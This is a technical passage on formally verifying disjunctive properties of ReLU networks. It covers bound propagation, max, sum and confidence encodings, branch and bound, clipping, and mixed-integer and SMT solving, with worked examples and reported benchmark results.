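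Because each slope applies to the whole ball, optimised slopes have the same limit as constant weights, which is −0.35 at a radius of 0.45. Splitting the added neuron into its active and inactive cases does not help by itself. At x1 = 0, the relaxation still allows ReLU(x1) and ReLU(−x1) to both equal 0.225. Both margins can then be −0.35 at x2 = 0.45, and this point belongs to both cases. The bound improves only if the verifier also uses the split to tighten the bounds on the original hidden neurons, or splits those neurons directly.

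### Where the extra layers lose precision

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no finite ReLU network can compute max(x, y) in a way that gives exact bounds on every box when neurons are relaxed one at a time, even with the triangle relaxation. This result looks discouraging for this approach.

However, their definition of exactness covers both the lower and upper bounds, and an "or" needs only the lower one. If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the formula y + ReLU(x − y) has the correct lower bound of 0. Only the upper bound is loose, at 1.5 instead of 1, because it replaces the ReLU with its chord.

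The chord does loosen the bound when the added layers encode an "and". The minimum of two margins is min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). Because the ReLU is subtracted, a lower bound on the minimum needs an upper bound on the ReLU, which is the chord. Suppose that a and b are two inputs between 0 and 1 and the property is that both are non-negative. Checking them separately gives a lower bound of 0 for each, which proves the property. The encoded version gives a − (a − b + 1)/2 = (a + b − 1)/2, whose minimum is −0.5, which is too loose to prove the property. It is therefore better to check the parts of an outer "and" separately than to encode it in the network.

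Some ways of passing a margin through the new layer also loosen the bound. The identity a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) is exact and needs no precomputed l, but it adds two neurons, both unstable if a can have either sign. In the running example at a radius of 0.3, passing g1 through this way lowers the best possible bound on M from 0.1 to about −0.23.

### Adding the margins up

Another encoding replaces the maximum with a sum:

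some gi > 0   exactly when   ReLU(g1) + … + ReLU(gm) > 0.

Each term is zero or positive, so the sum is positive exactly when at least one term is. Computing the sum takes one layer with one ReLU per disjunct. A bound propagator replaces each term with αi·gi, so the slopes αi again act as weights, but they no longer have to sum to 1.

At a radius of 0.3, each margin in the running example lies between −0.5 and 1.3. The upper limit is further from zero than the lower one, so the rules of CROWN and DeepPoly set both slopes to 1. The bound is then the minimum of 0.8 − 2·x2, which is 0.2. This is positive, so it proves the property. The same rules failed when the "or" was encoded as a maximum, because a slope of 1 there removes one of the disjuncts.

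The sum is never negative, so "the sum is at least 0" is true of every network, including unsafe ones. The verifier must therefore prove that the sum is strictly positive. It cannot do this for the running example at a radius of exactly 1, because the scores tie at the point (0, 1) and the sum is 0 there. The sum would also be 0 if both margins were −5, so unlike the maximum, it does not distinguish these two cases.

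Solvers that work with rounded numbers may also fail to distinguish zero from a tiny positive value. Bunel and colleagues had this problem even with the maximum. When they used a mixed-integer solver to search for any input with an output of at most 0, it sometimes stopped at a solution with value 0 that was not a real counterexample. Of the variants they compared on 500 collision-detection problems, only the one that minimised the output got every answer right.

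### Confidence and top-k properties

*Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) extends the sum encoding to formulas that mix "and" and "or", in order to verify properties that involve a classifier's confidence. In one example, a network recognises a horse with 85.64% confidence, and a perturbation of 16/255 per pixel changes the answer to "deer" with 24.13% confidence. A system that ignores low-confidence answers might tolerate this error.

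Their grammar allows any combination, by "and" and "or", of linear conditions on the scores and comparisons of a class's confidence with a constant. Confidence here means the softmax value as a percentage, which for class t among m classes is

100·e^(yt) / (e^(y1) + … + e^(ym)).

The grammar covers several kinds of robustness:

- Relaxed robustness: the class stays the same or the confidence in the new answer is below a threshold τ.
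- Strong robustness: the class stays the same and its confidence stays above a threshold, provided that the original image had high confidence.
- Smoothness: the confidence in the original class changes by less than a given amount.
- Top-k robustness: the set of the k highest-scoring classes stays the same. A relaxed version requires this only for some k up to a limit K, and an "affinity" version also requires the set to lie within a group of classes that the user considers similar, such as cars and trucks.

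Softmax is not linear, so Afzal and colleagues replace each confidence condition by a stricter one on score differences. If all but the two largest terms are dropped from the denominator, the confidence can only go up. So if class t leads its strongest rival by less than

δ = −ln(100/τ − 1),

its confidence is certainly below τ. For a threshold of 80%, δ is ln 4, or about 1.39. "Class t leads its strongest rival by less than δ" means that at least one other class is within δ of it, which is an "or" with m − 1 disjuncts. "Confidence above τ" becomes an "and" in the same way, with a larger δ.

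Proofs that use the approximation are still valid, but a counterexample's real confidence may be far below the threshold. If the top class leads nine tied rivals by ln 4, its confidence is 4/(4 + 9), or about 31%. A verifier using the 80% threshold could report this as a confident mistake, so a user should compute the real softmax value of any counterexample. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) had already used the top class's lead to bound softmax, for properties that compare two inputs. Fixing the threshold in advance removes the exponentials, so any verifier for linear conditions can be used.

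### Alternating "and" and "or"

The layers of Afzal and colleagues compute the counterexample query instead of the safe property. The idea comes from the 3-SAT construction in the proof of NP-completeness. (*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses the same construction to turn logic formulas into test problems for verifiers, with one neuron per clause.)

A sum of ReLUs can express an "and" or an "or". For an "and" of conditions of the form "expression ≤ 0", a sum of 0 means true, while for an "or" of conditions of the form "expression > 0", a positive sum means true. Because these signals are opposite, the output of one cannot feed directly into the other. A "flip" between levels fixes this by replacing a signal v with b − v, where b is a constant. A small tolerance η separates the two signals, so that a true "and" produces at most η and a true "or" at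 least η. For k inputs, b is η(1 + 1/k) at an "and" and 2η at an "or". The experiments use η = 0.0001.

The counterexample query of the running example is "g1 ≤ 0 and g2 ≤ 0". After the constants are combined, the layers compute

y = ReLU(g1 + η/2) + ReLU(g2 + η/2).

If both margins are zero or negative, each term is at most η/2, so y is at most η. A verifier that proves y > η on the whole square therefore rules out every counterexample.

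The soundness theorem guarantees that a proof for the extended network is also a proof for the original one, but a counterexample may be false. For instance, if both margins equal 0.00004, y is 0.00018, which is above η. If the first margin is 0.00004 and the second is −1, y is 0.00009. This is below η, so the verifier reports a violation even though the first disjunct holds. For queries in conjunctive or disjunctive normal form, Afzal and colleagues show that a false counterexample misses each required condition by at most 2η, here 0.0002. They saw no false counterexamples in their experiments. A smaller η reduces the error, but η must stay above the solver's numerical precision.

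The number of added neurons grows only in proportion to the length of the formula, which avoids the exponential blow-up of a normal form. But nesting can destroy the cancellation on which the weighted average depends. Suppose that each disjunct in the running example becomes an "and" with a second condition that always holds comfortably. The layers now compute

y = ReLU(1.5η − ReLU(η − g1)) + ReLU(1.5η − ReLU(η − g2)).

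The inner ReLU outputs 0 whether a margin is barely large enough or far above zero, so a large surplus in one disjunct can no longer offset a deficit in the other. At a radius of 0.3, the margins at the corner (0.3, 0.3) are −0.5 and 0.7. If the first outer neuron has slope α1, it lowers the bound there by about 0.5·α1, while the second can raise it by at most 0.00015. So α1 must be almost 0, as must the other slope by symmetry. The resulting bound is too small to exceed η, so the verifier can't prove the property without splitting. The distributive law would give the original clause "g1 ≥ 0 or g2 ≥ 0", which can be proved using equal weights, with a bound of 0.1.

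This is less of a problem for an "and" of several "or"s, because the outer neuron for each "or" is inactive whenever that "or" holds by at least a small margin. When the verifier computes that neuron's bounds, it effectively checks the "or" separately.

### The experiments

Afzal and colleagues ran 8,870 benchmarks on networks from past verification competitions. For each property and threshold, they drew on 90 problems for MNIST digits, 305 for CIFAR-10, 45 for German traffic signs and 18 for ImageNet. The largest network, an ImageNet classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters.

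The paper compares adding layers with giving the formula to a solver directly. Marabou accepts such formulas as constraints, so it could run both versions, but it ran out of memory on many of the larger problems, and the comparison covers only MNIST. Marabou did better with added layers than with direct constraints, and α,β-CROWN with added layers did better than both. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give the numbers. The gap between the two tools is weak evidence about the encoding because α,β-CROWN also has faster bounds and a built-in search for counterexamples, so comparing the two versions of Marabou is the fairer test.

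The paper does give figures for the top-k properties, obtained with α,β-CROWN for k = 2. The percentages below are shares of all problems in each dataset.

| Property | MNIST proved | MNIST timed out | CIFAR-10 proved | CIFAR-10 timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness | 70% | 10% | 72.1% | 13.4% |
| Top-2 | 68.1% | 8.5% | 45.2% | 41.3% |
| Top-2, relaxed | 82.2% | 7.8% | 51.5% | 39.3% |
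| Top-2, affinity | 78.9% | 3.3% | 53.1% | 37.4% |

Top-2 robustness may well be harder to prove than standard robustness because the runner-up must also keep its place. But the relaxed version holds if the top class stays the same, so every image with standard robustness also has this weaker property. On CIFAR-10, the verifier proved standard robustness for 220 problems but the weaker property for only 157, so it missed at least 63 problems where the weaker property holds. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the nested formula makes the search harder.

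Relaxed robustness gave better results. On MNIST, the number of proved cases increased with the confidence threshold, and none timed out above 80%. For traffic signs, the threshold made no difference, and every level up to 98% gave 42 counterexamples, three timeouts and no proofs. The traffic-sign networks were 100% confident on all the original images and stayed confident when they were wrong. One classified an 80 km/h sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence after a perturbation of 5/255.

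The result for the 138-million-parameter network is also less impressive than the network's size suggests. The method can run on it, but timed out at every threshold on 11 of the 18 problems. It proved six others under standard robustness. For the last, it found a counterexample under standard robustness, timed out at thresholds of 60% and 80%, and proved the property at 90% and 95%.

### Simplifying the formula first

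Some of these properties need no nested layers. Let a be the top class of the original image and b the runner-up. Relaxed top-2 robustness requires that a stays on top or that a and b remain the top two, which is equivalent to a beating every class other than b. If a also beats b, it is on top; otherwise, a and b are still the top two. With ten classes, the property is therefore an "and" of eight ordinary margins, one fewer than standard robustness. A verifier that checked these margins directly would have proved at least the 220 CIFAR-10 cases.

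If every class belongs to at least one group, the affinity version also reduces to eight or nine margins, depending on whether a and b share a group.

Relaxed robustness also becomes simpler, though it keeps its "or". For a ten-class network, the paper's formula expands into 90 clauses with ten disjuncts each. If the threshold is above 50%, δ is positive, and we only need to require that each of the nine wrong classes has some other class within δ of it. This leaves nine "or" properties with nine disjuncts each, which a verifier can check one by one.

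Afzal and colleagues did not compare added layers with direct handling inside α,β-CROWN, because they found no interface in the tool for complex properties. The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues describes such an interface, which rewrites mixed formulas into conjunctive normal form. The tutorial also lists maximum and minimum among the operations the tool can bound, so a user can append a maximum without building it from ReLUs.

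When a formula has few clauses, handling them directly avoids the tolerance η and the losses from nesting. Added layers are more useful when there would be thousands of clauses, or when the verifier is closed software that accepts only one output. For a single "or", added layers can also give a better bound than testing each disjunct separately, if the verifier optimises its slopes.

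## When the bounds are inconclusive: attack, split, clip or solve exactly

A negative lower bound means either that the bound is loose or that the network violates the property. In the running example, the best joint bound on the whole square of radius ε is 1 − 3ε. This bound is −0.35 at ε = 0.45, where the property is true, and −2.6 at ε = 1.2, where it is false.

A first test is to run the network at the input where the linear program over the two bounds reaches its minimum, which is (0, ε). This takes almost no time. At (0, 0.45) both true margins are 0.55, so this input is not a counterexample, and the bound is 0.9 too low there. At (0, 1.2) both margins are −0.2, which disproves the property. If the test finds no counterexample, the verifier has to search harder for one or tighten the bound.

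### Attacking the largest margin

An attack searches for a counterexample by following gradients. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from many random inputs in the ball. It moves each coordinate by a fixed step in the direction that lowers an objective, then returns any coordinate that has left the ball to the edge. For an "or" property, the objective should be the largest margin G(x), because a counterexample is a single input where all the margins are negative.

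In the running example with a radius of 1.2, an attack starts at (0.3, 0.1) and uses a step of 0.4. The larger margin at that point is g2 = 1 − x2, so the attack keeps x1 fixed and raises x2 to 0.5, 0.9 and then 1.2, the edge of the allowed range. The largest margin falls from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, so the third step produces a counterexample.

An attack on an "A or B" property must make both margins negative at the same input. At a radius of 0.45, an attack on g1 alone reaches −1.25 at (0.45, 0.45), but the property still holds there because g2 is 0.55. An attack written for ordinary robustness would count this point as a success, since one negative margin violates an "and" property. Minimising the sum of the margins has the same flaw, because the sum is −0.7 at this point even though the property holds.

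The largest margin can be hard to minimize near inputs where two margins tie, because its gradient can change abruptly there. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the margins are x − 0.1 and −x − 0.1. The larger one is |x| − 0.1, so every input within 0.1 of zero is a counterexample. From x = 0.15, a step of 0.3 leads to −0.15, and the next leads back to 0.15. The attack can alternate between these two points forever, each time lowering one margin and raising the other. A step of 0.15 would have reached the counterexample at 0. Attacks on "or" properties therefore benefit from steps that shrink over time and from restarts at new inputs. In the running example, the tie at x1 = 0 is harmless because the largest margin is 1 − x2 on both sides.

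An attack takes little compute, so it can come first, although failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the property holds. Li and colleagues describe a pipeline in which α,β-CROWN runs projected gradient descent on a large batch of inputs, makes one bounding pass, and then starts to split the problem. It attacks again inside the smaller regions, where counterexamples may be easier to find.

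### Splitting the inputs

Branch and bound divides the ball into cases that together cover it and bounds each one separately. The verifier discards every case in which it has proved the property and divides the others again. When no case is left, the property holds on the whole ball.

With an "or" property, different disjuncts can prove different cases. In the running example at a radius of 0.45, a cut at x1 = 0 makes both unstable neurons stable, so the linear bounds become exact:

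| Half of the square | g1 | Minimum of g1 | g2 | Minimum of g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0 | 1 − x2 | 0.55 | 1 + 4·x1 − x2 | −1.25 |
| x1 ≥ 0 | 1 − 4·x1 − x2 | −1.25 | 1 − x2 | 0.55 |

Bounding the first disjunct proves the property on the left half, and bounding the second proves it on the right half. Both bounds are 0.55, the true min-max value. Cutting the square in two allows different weights on each half, which removes the looseness caused by using constant weights on the whole square.

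The cut does not have to be at 0. On the upper edge, where x2 = 0.45, g1 stays non-negative up to x1 = 0.1375 and g2 down to x1 = −0.1375, so any cut between these two values works. For a radius ε, the disjuncts overlap on that edge in a strip of width (1 − ε)/2. At a radius of 0.9 the strip is only 0.05 wide, and if the square were not centred on it, a verifier that always cuts boxes in half could need several cuts before one falls inside it.

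If the disjuncts meet without overlapping, the splitting may never end. For example, at least one of the margins x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 is non-negative at every input. But any box whose interior is crossed by the diagonal x1 = x2 contains points where the first margin is negative and others where the second is. A verifier that checks the disjuncts separately will therefore always have unresolved boxes along the diagonal, however small it makes them. The average of the two margins is 0 everywhere, which proves the property without any splitting.

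For an "or" property, α,β-CROWN checks each disjunct separately on each box. For an "and" property, Li and colleagues explain, the tool adds each condition to its list of open problems as a separate entry and must resolve them all. It groups constraints joined by "and" in the query file into one vector of margins, and turns alternatives joined by "or" into separate entries. The rule for an "or" property, as described, does not average the disjuncts, so it would have to split the running example at a radius of 0.3, where equal weights give a bound of 0.1 without splitting. A user can bring the weights back by appending the maximum to the network as an extra layer, provided that the tool optimises that layer's slopes.

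Choosing the right coordinate to cut saves work. The simplest rule is to cut the longest edge. In the running example both edges are equally long, so the verifier may cut x2 first. If it does, neither half passes the separate checks, and it has to cut both halves again at x1 = 0, which makes four boxes instead of two. The tutorial's other rule is to multiply each edge's length by the absolute value of that coordinate's coefficient in the linear lower bound, and cut the coordinate with the largest product. The products are 1.8 for x1 and 0.9 for x2, so the verifier cuts x1.

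A GPU can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. The ACAS Xu settings that MathWorks reproduces skip the initial bounding pass and use plain CROWN to bound cases in batches of 1,000. But halving every side of an n-dimensional box produces 2^n boxes, which is 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and 2^3072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

### Splitting the neurons

Verifiers for images usually split neurons instead. One case assumes that the input z of an unstable neuron is at least 0, and the other that it is at most 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the verifier no longer needs a chord for it. But the inputs that satisfy a case's assumption no longer form a box, and if the verifier minimises a bound over the whole original box, it may pick an input that violates the assumption.

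β-CROWN takes the assumption into account through a multiplier β ≥ 0:

in the case z ≤ 0:   g(x) ≥ g(x) + β·z(x)

in the case z ≥ 0:   g(x) ≥ g(x) − β·z(x)

The added term is never positive within the case, so a lower bound on the right-hand side over the whole ball is also a lower bound on g within the case. Outside the case, the term is positive and raises the right-hand side, so those inputs are less likely to attain the minimum.

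In the running example at a radius of 0.45, suppose the verifier splits the neuron with input x1 and keeps the old limits for the neuron with input −x1. In the inactive case, ReLU(x1) is 0 and g1 = 1 − x2, which is at least 0.55, so this case is finished.

In the active case the verifier needs g2, whose linear lower bound is still 0.1 + 2·x1 − x2. This bound falls to −1.25 at (−0.45, 0.45), an input that violates the assumption x1 ≥ 0. Under that assumption 2·x1 is nonnegative, so subtracting it leaves a valid lower bound of 0.1 − x2, which is at least −0.35. Combining the disjuncts gives a tighter result. Since g1 is now exactly 1 − 4·x1 − x2, weighting g1 by 1/3 and the bound on g2 by 2/3 cancels x1 and leaves 0.4 − x2, which is at least −0.05.

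The bound is still negative because the other neuron's chord uses limits that are too wide. Splitting that neuron as well gives 0.55 in both remaining cases. The verifier could have avoided this second split by using x1 ≥ 0 to show that the other neuron is inactive. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing tools usually compute the hidden neurons' limits once at the start and keep them, because recomputing them for every case would take too long.

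Any multipliers β ≥ 0 give a sound bound, so a verifier can tune them by gradient ascent along with the slopes and weights. On a common CIFAR-10 benchmark, β-CROWN was up to a thousand times faster than older verifiers, which solved a linear program in every case.

With U unstable neurons there are at most 2^U final cases. In each, every margin is linear, so the best multipliers give the exact minimum of a single margin. For an "or" property, computing these minima separately does not make the method complete. For example, the margins x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 contain no neuron to split, and both minima are negative even though at least one margin is nonnegative at every input. A verifier that splits only neurons must therefore combine the disjuncts in the final cases, using weights or the linear program with the variable t. If the result is negative, the program's optimal input is a real counterexample.

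### Which neuron to split

The order of the splits can greatly change the size of the search. Swisa and Katz give a small example with the output −ReLU(2·x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 lies between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1. The solver must determine whether the output can be −0.5 or less. If it splits the first neuron first, the inactive case requires x1 ≤ 0. Then x1 − x2 cannot be positive either, so the output is 0 and the solver can rule out this case. If it splits the second neuron first, the first neuron's state is still undetermined in both cases.

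Common rules select neurons whose limits are balanced around zero, whose past splits helped most, or whose estimated effect on the bound is largest. Swisa and Katz trained a reinforcement-learning agent to choose instead. The agent selects a neuron and the state to try first, and its penalty for each choice is the number of splits that follow, divided by the largest possible number. It trained for about two hours in total, first by imitating the fixed rules and then from its own searches.

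They tested it in Marabou on the ACAS Xu networks, using four safety properties on 45 networks and 3,000 robustness queries on one of those networks. Half of the safety queries concern φ3 and φ4, which are "or" properties. The agent solved more queries than Marabou's fixed rules and reduced the average time by 6% to 56%. Training the agent saves time overall only if it is then used on many related queries, so it suits a developer who checks one family of networks repeatedly.

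For an "or" property, a score based on one margin can favour a neuron that tightens the bound on a disjunct that is false in that case anyway.

### Clipping away what the bounds have proved

A verifier that splits an unproved box normally keeps all of it, although the linear bounds may already prove the property on a large part. Clipping discards that part. At a counterexample every margin is negative, so every linear lower bound is negative too. In the running example at a radius of 0.45, a counterexample must satisfy

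0.1 − 2·x1 − x2 ≤ 0   and   0.1 + 2·x1 − x2 ≤ 0.

Since x2 is at most 0.45, the first inequality requires x1 ≥ −0.175 and the second requires x1 ≤ 0.175. Adding the two inequalities cancels x1 and gives x2 ≥ 0.1. Any counterexample must therefore lie in a box that covers 15% of the original square.

The limits on x1 are the same ones INVPROP found earlier, so redrawing the chords between them raises the joint bound from −0.35 to 0.20, as before, and proves the property without a split.

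Clipping can also finish the proof without averaging. The new bounds, 0.65 − 2·x1 − x2 and 0.65 + 2·x1 − x2, each have a minimum of −0.15, so neither proves its disjunct. Clipping a second time restricts any counterexample to x1 ≥ 0.1 by the first bound and x1 ≤ −0.1 by the second. No input satisfies both, so there is no counterexample.

INVPROP needs new backward substitutions to find its limits, whereas clipping reuses linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. In an example from Zhou and colleagues with up to 1,600 unstable neurons, recomputing all the bounds takes 10 seconds per case, and re-evaluating the stored ones on a smaller box takes 0.3 seconds.

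The method has two forms. The first, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box using one inequality at a time. To find a new limit for one coordinate, it sets all the others to the values that make the inequality easiest to satisfy, then solves for that coordinate. In the running example, this finds both limits on x1 but not x2 ≥ 0.1, which follows only from the two inequalities together.

Complete clipping leaves the box alone and improves the limits of individual neurons. To minimise a linear function a·x + c over a box with centre x̂ and half-widths εj, subject to one inequality q·x + h ≤ 0, it computes

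max over β ≥ 0 of   (a + β·q)·x̂ − Σj |aj + β·qj|·εj + c + β·h.

This function of β is piecewise linear, and its slope changes only where some aj + β·qj is zero. Sorting these points gives the exact maximum in O(n log n) time for n inputs. Zhou and colleagues show that this procedure is the same as the greedy solution to the fractional knapsack problem.

With two disjuncts, this formula also finds the best weights. In the running example, we minimise the bound on g2 over the inputs where the bound on g1 is not positive. The best β is 1 and the result is −0.7. Dividing by 1 + β turns the multipliers into weights of one half each and gives −0.35, the same joint bound as before.

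When there are several inequalities, complete clipping adjusts one multiplier at a time. The result is always sound but may not be the best possible, and the search can get stuck when there is cancellation between disjuncts. Proving x2 ≥ 0.1 requires both multipliers to be 1/2, but raising either one alone from zero makes the bound worse, so the search stays at the old limit of −0.45.

Joint clipping is valid only for "or" properties. Zhou and colleagues write their rule for conditions joined by "and", which is correct if those conditions describe the query but not if they describe the safe property. Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1 and the safe property is "x + 0.5 ≥ 0 and 0.5 − x ≥ 0". This property fails at x = 1. Clipping with both conditions would keep only inputs with x ≤ −0.5 and x ≥ 0.5. No input satisfies both, so the verifier would wrongly report the property as proved. An "and"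 property needs a separate copy of the box for each condition.

The assumptions from neuron splits can clip the input too. In the paper's worked example, the network is

f = ReLU(x1 − 7·x2 + 6) − ReLU(5·x1 − x2 − 7)

with x1 between −1 and 2 and x2 between −2 and 1, and the property is f ≥ 0. CROWN's lower bound is about −3.17. If the first neuron is inactive, relaxed clipping narrows the inputs to x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 5/7, which makes the second neuron inactive as well. The output is then 0, so the property holds in this case. The paper still gets −2 from relaxed clipping because it keeps a slope of 1 for the first neuron, whereas a slope of 0 would finish the case. Complete clipping finishes it with either slope.

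The example covers only that one case, and the property is false. At (2, 1) the neurons output 1 and 2, so f is −1. CROWN's bound is also lowest at this input, so running the network there would have disproved the property before any splitting.

### What clipping gains in practice

Zhou and colleagues added clipping to α,β-CROWN. On benchmarks with few inputs, where the tool splits the input box, they counted the cases and the total time for the properties it proved:

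| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million cases, 281 s | 2.6 million cases, 150 s | 1.5 million cases, 169 s |
| Neural controllers (lsnc) | 142 million cases, 115 s | 66 million cases, 98 s | 5.3 million cases, 84 s |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million cases, 1,581 s | 2.3 million cases, 1,166 s | 2.1 million cases, 2,846 s |

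The relaxed version in the table clips after each split, so the two halves can shrink differently. Complete clipping always needs the fewest cases, but on the last benchmark it takes almost twice as long as no clipping.

The number of proofs rose from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu and stayed the same on the other two. Most ACAS Xu queries take about a second with or without clipping, so the time savings come from a few hard ones. Complete clipping produced the additional proof in 7 seconds, on a query where α,β-CROWN had timed out.

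The largest gains were in proving the stability of controllers for simulated drones. Each task is an implication, equivalent to the "or" property that either the state is outside a certain region or a measure of instability decreases. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish the smaller drone task within three days. Relaxed clipping proved it in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22. Only complete clipping proved the larger task, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion cases.

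The gains were smaller for image classifiers. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, β-CROWN proved 119 properties alone, 126 with clipping, and 131 when cutting planes inferred from settled cases were also added. At most 168 of the properties could be true. These are ordinary robustness properties, so the improvement comes from the neuron splits rather than from several disjuncts.

Clipping every neuron can take too long. On one CIFAR-10 network, clipping the 20 most promising neurons per layer proved 86 properties in 4.2 seconds each. Clipping every neuron reduced the number of cases by more than half, but took 8.2 seconds each and proved one fewer property. On the neural controllers, though, clipping every neuron was fastest.

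A general-purpose solver would be far too slow for clipping. On one hard ACAS Xu query, the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for a round of clipping even when limited to ten iterations, while the specialised method took 0.0028 seconds with similar accuracy. A Google solver designed for GPUs often failed to return a valid bound within such limits.

### Exact solving by mixed-integer programming

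Instead of tightening the bounds, one can describe the network exactly as a mixed-integer program and give the whole problem to a solver. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u and output h, let a be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The following inequalities then describe the ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0,   h ≥ z,   h ≤ u·a,   h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give h = z. If a = 0, the first and third give h = 0. This is called a big-M encoding, after the large constants (here u and −l) that switch off an inequality when it should not apply. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) proves that this encoding is equivalent to the ReLU.

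An "or" property needs no further 0-or-1 variables, because its query is just a list of linear constraints that must hold together. With the variable t for the largest margin, the running example at a radius of 0.45 becomes:

```
minimise t subject to
  1 - 4*h1 - x2 <= t
  1 - 4*h2 - x2 <= t
  h1 >= 0,  h1 >= x1,   h1 <= 0.45*a1,  h1 <= x1 + 0.45*(1 - a1)
  h2 >= 0,  h2 >= -x1,  h2 <= 0.45*a2,  h2 <= -x1 + 0.45*(1 - a2)
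  -0.45 <= x1 <= 0.45,  -0.45 <= x2 <= 0.45
  a1 and a2 are 0 or 1
```

The third hidden neuron is always active, so x2 replaces it. The solver first lets a1 and a2 take any value between 0 and 1, then fixes them one by one:

| a1 | a2 | Smallest t |
|---|---|---|
| any value from 0 to 1 | any value from 0 to 1 | −0.35 |
| 0 | any value from 0 to 1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | any value from 0 to 1 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
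| 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

The bounds match those from neuron splitting with the best weights, because letting a range from 0 to 1 gives the triangle relaxation of each ReLU. The final answer is the exact min-max value, 0.55. To establish only the verdict, the solver can stop once the bound in every open case is positive.

Ordinary robustness is harder to encode because it needs either one query per wrong class or a maximum over the wrong classes. Tjeng and colleagues encode the maximum, using one 0-or-1 variable per wrong class and a constraint that exactly one of them is 1. They first remove any class whose score has an upper limit below another's lower limit, since that class can't have the highest score.

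The limits l and u strongly affect the solving time. If we replace both constants of 0.45 in the running example with 10, the encoding is still exact, but the first relaxation gives −19.45 instead of −0.35. With limits this loose in a larger network, the solver would have to split many more neurons. Tjeng and colleagues tested the effect on a robustly trained MNIST network with a radius of 0.1. Their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, including 3.4 seconds to compute the limits. When they computed the limits for all possible images instead of only those in the ball, the average time rose to 58 seconds and the number of cases rose from about 2 to 650.

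They also save time by starting with interval arithmetic and solving linear programs only for neurons that are still unstable. With these improvements, the method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. It could handle some networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely because most of their neurons were stable in such small balls.

Even with good bounds on a neuron's input, the big-M encoding is looser than it could be because it treats that input as a single number. *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, by Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues, divides the terms of the neuron's weighted sum into groups and gives each group its own variable. One group gives the big-M encoding, and one group per input gives the tightest possible encoding of a single neuron, which can be too large to solve quickly. In the paper's experiments, using a few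 groups solved 25% more problems within an hour than big-M and was about 2.2 times faster on average.

### SMT solvers and learning from failed cases

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, accepts the linear constraints and the ReLUs directly and splits a ReLU into its two cases when necessary. As in mixed-integer programming, an "or" property adds only a few linear constraints, while an "and" property needs several queries or an extra disjunction to split on.

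NeuralSAT applies the DPLL(T) search mentioned earlier to the neurons' states. When a combination of states allows no counterexample, the solver records the reason as a new rule and never tries that combination again.

The running example at a radius of 0.45 shows how this works for an "or" property. A counterexample must make both margins, g1 and g2, negative. If the first neuron is inactive, g1 is at least 0.55, so the solver infers that this neuron must be active. It uses g2 in the same way to infer that the second neuron must be active. Both neurons can be active only at x1 = 0, where both margins equal 1 − x2, which is again at least 0.55. No counterexample exists, so the solver returns UNSAT.

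*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) extends this approach in the tool VeriStable. The tool checks which neurons have become stable under the current guesses, which leaves fewer combinations to try. It also uses restarts and parallel search, two techniques from industrial logic solvers. In the paper's preliminary results on MNIST and CIFAR networks, VeriStable outperformed α,β-CROWN.

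In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, Marabou completed 134 proofs on ACAS Xu and NeuralSAT completed 138, each in a little over 1,300 seconds. α,β-CROWN without clipping also completed 138, in 281 seconds. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, Marabou completed none. Exact solvers can therefore prove about as many properties as bound propagation on small networks, but bound propagation on graphics processors is faster and scales to much larger networks.

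### Which step to try when

The lowest value of G that an attack finds is an upper limit on the min-max value, and the verifier's bound is a lower limit. At a radius of 0.45, these limits are 0.55 and −0.35. When the attack's value is well above zero, as it is here, the verifier's bound is probably loose, and it is better to work on proving the property. When the value is just above zero, more restarts are worthwhile, and the proof may be long because the disjuncts may overlap only in thin strips.

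It makes sense to average the disjuncts and apply relaxed clipping before splitting anything. Both are quick, and for radii between 0.2 and 0.45 one or the other proves the running example on the undivided square. If both fail, the number of inputs is the best guide to what to split. Splitting the input box works well with up to about ten inputs, as in collision avoidance and control, and complete clipping is worth trying if the hidden layers are small. With hundreds of inputs or more, the verifier should split neurons and limit clipping to the most influential ones.

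Mixed-integer programming is a good choice when only a few dozen neurons are unstable or when the user needs the exact min-max value. It can also resolve cases that branch and bound leaves open. SMT solvers are most useful when the property contains extra logic that is hard to write as a list of margins.

If every method runs out of time, the user can try a smaller radius. A property that holds on a ball also holds on every smaller ball with the same centre, so the user can bisect between the largest proved radius and the smallest failed one. The resulting certificate is valid but covers a smaller ball than intended.

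## One perturbation applied to several inputs

Most disjuncts so far have been conditions on a single run of the network. In the most studied kind of "or" property, each disjunct is a condition on a different run, and the same perturbation is applied to every run's input.

An ordinary attack on an image classifier computes a new perturbation for each image, so the attacker must know the image in advance. According to Banerjee and Singh, such attacks are rarely practical, and realistic attacks use one perturbation for many inputs. For example, a sticker on a camera changes every picture the camera takes. When an attacker adds the same perturbation δ to every input, δ is called a universal perturbation. A faulty sensor that distorts all its readings identically has the same effect without an attacker.

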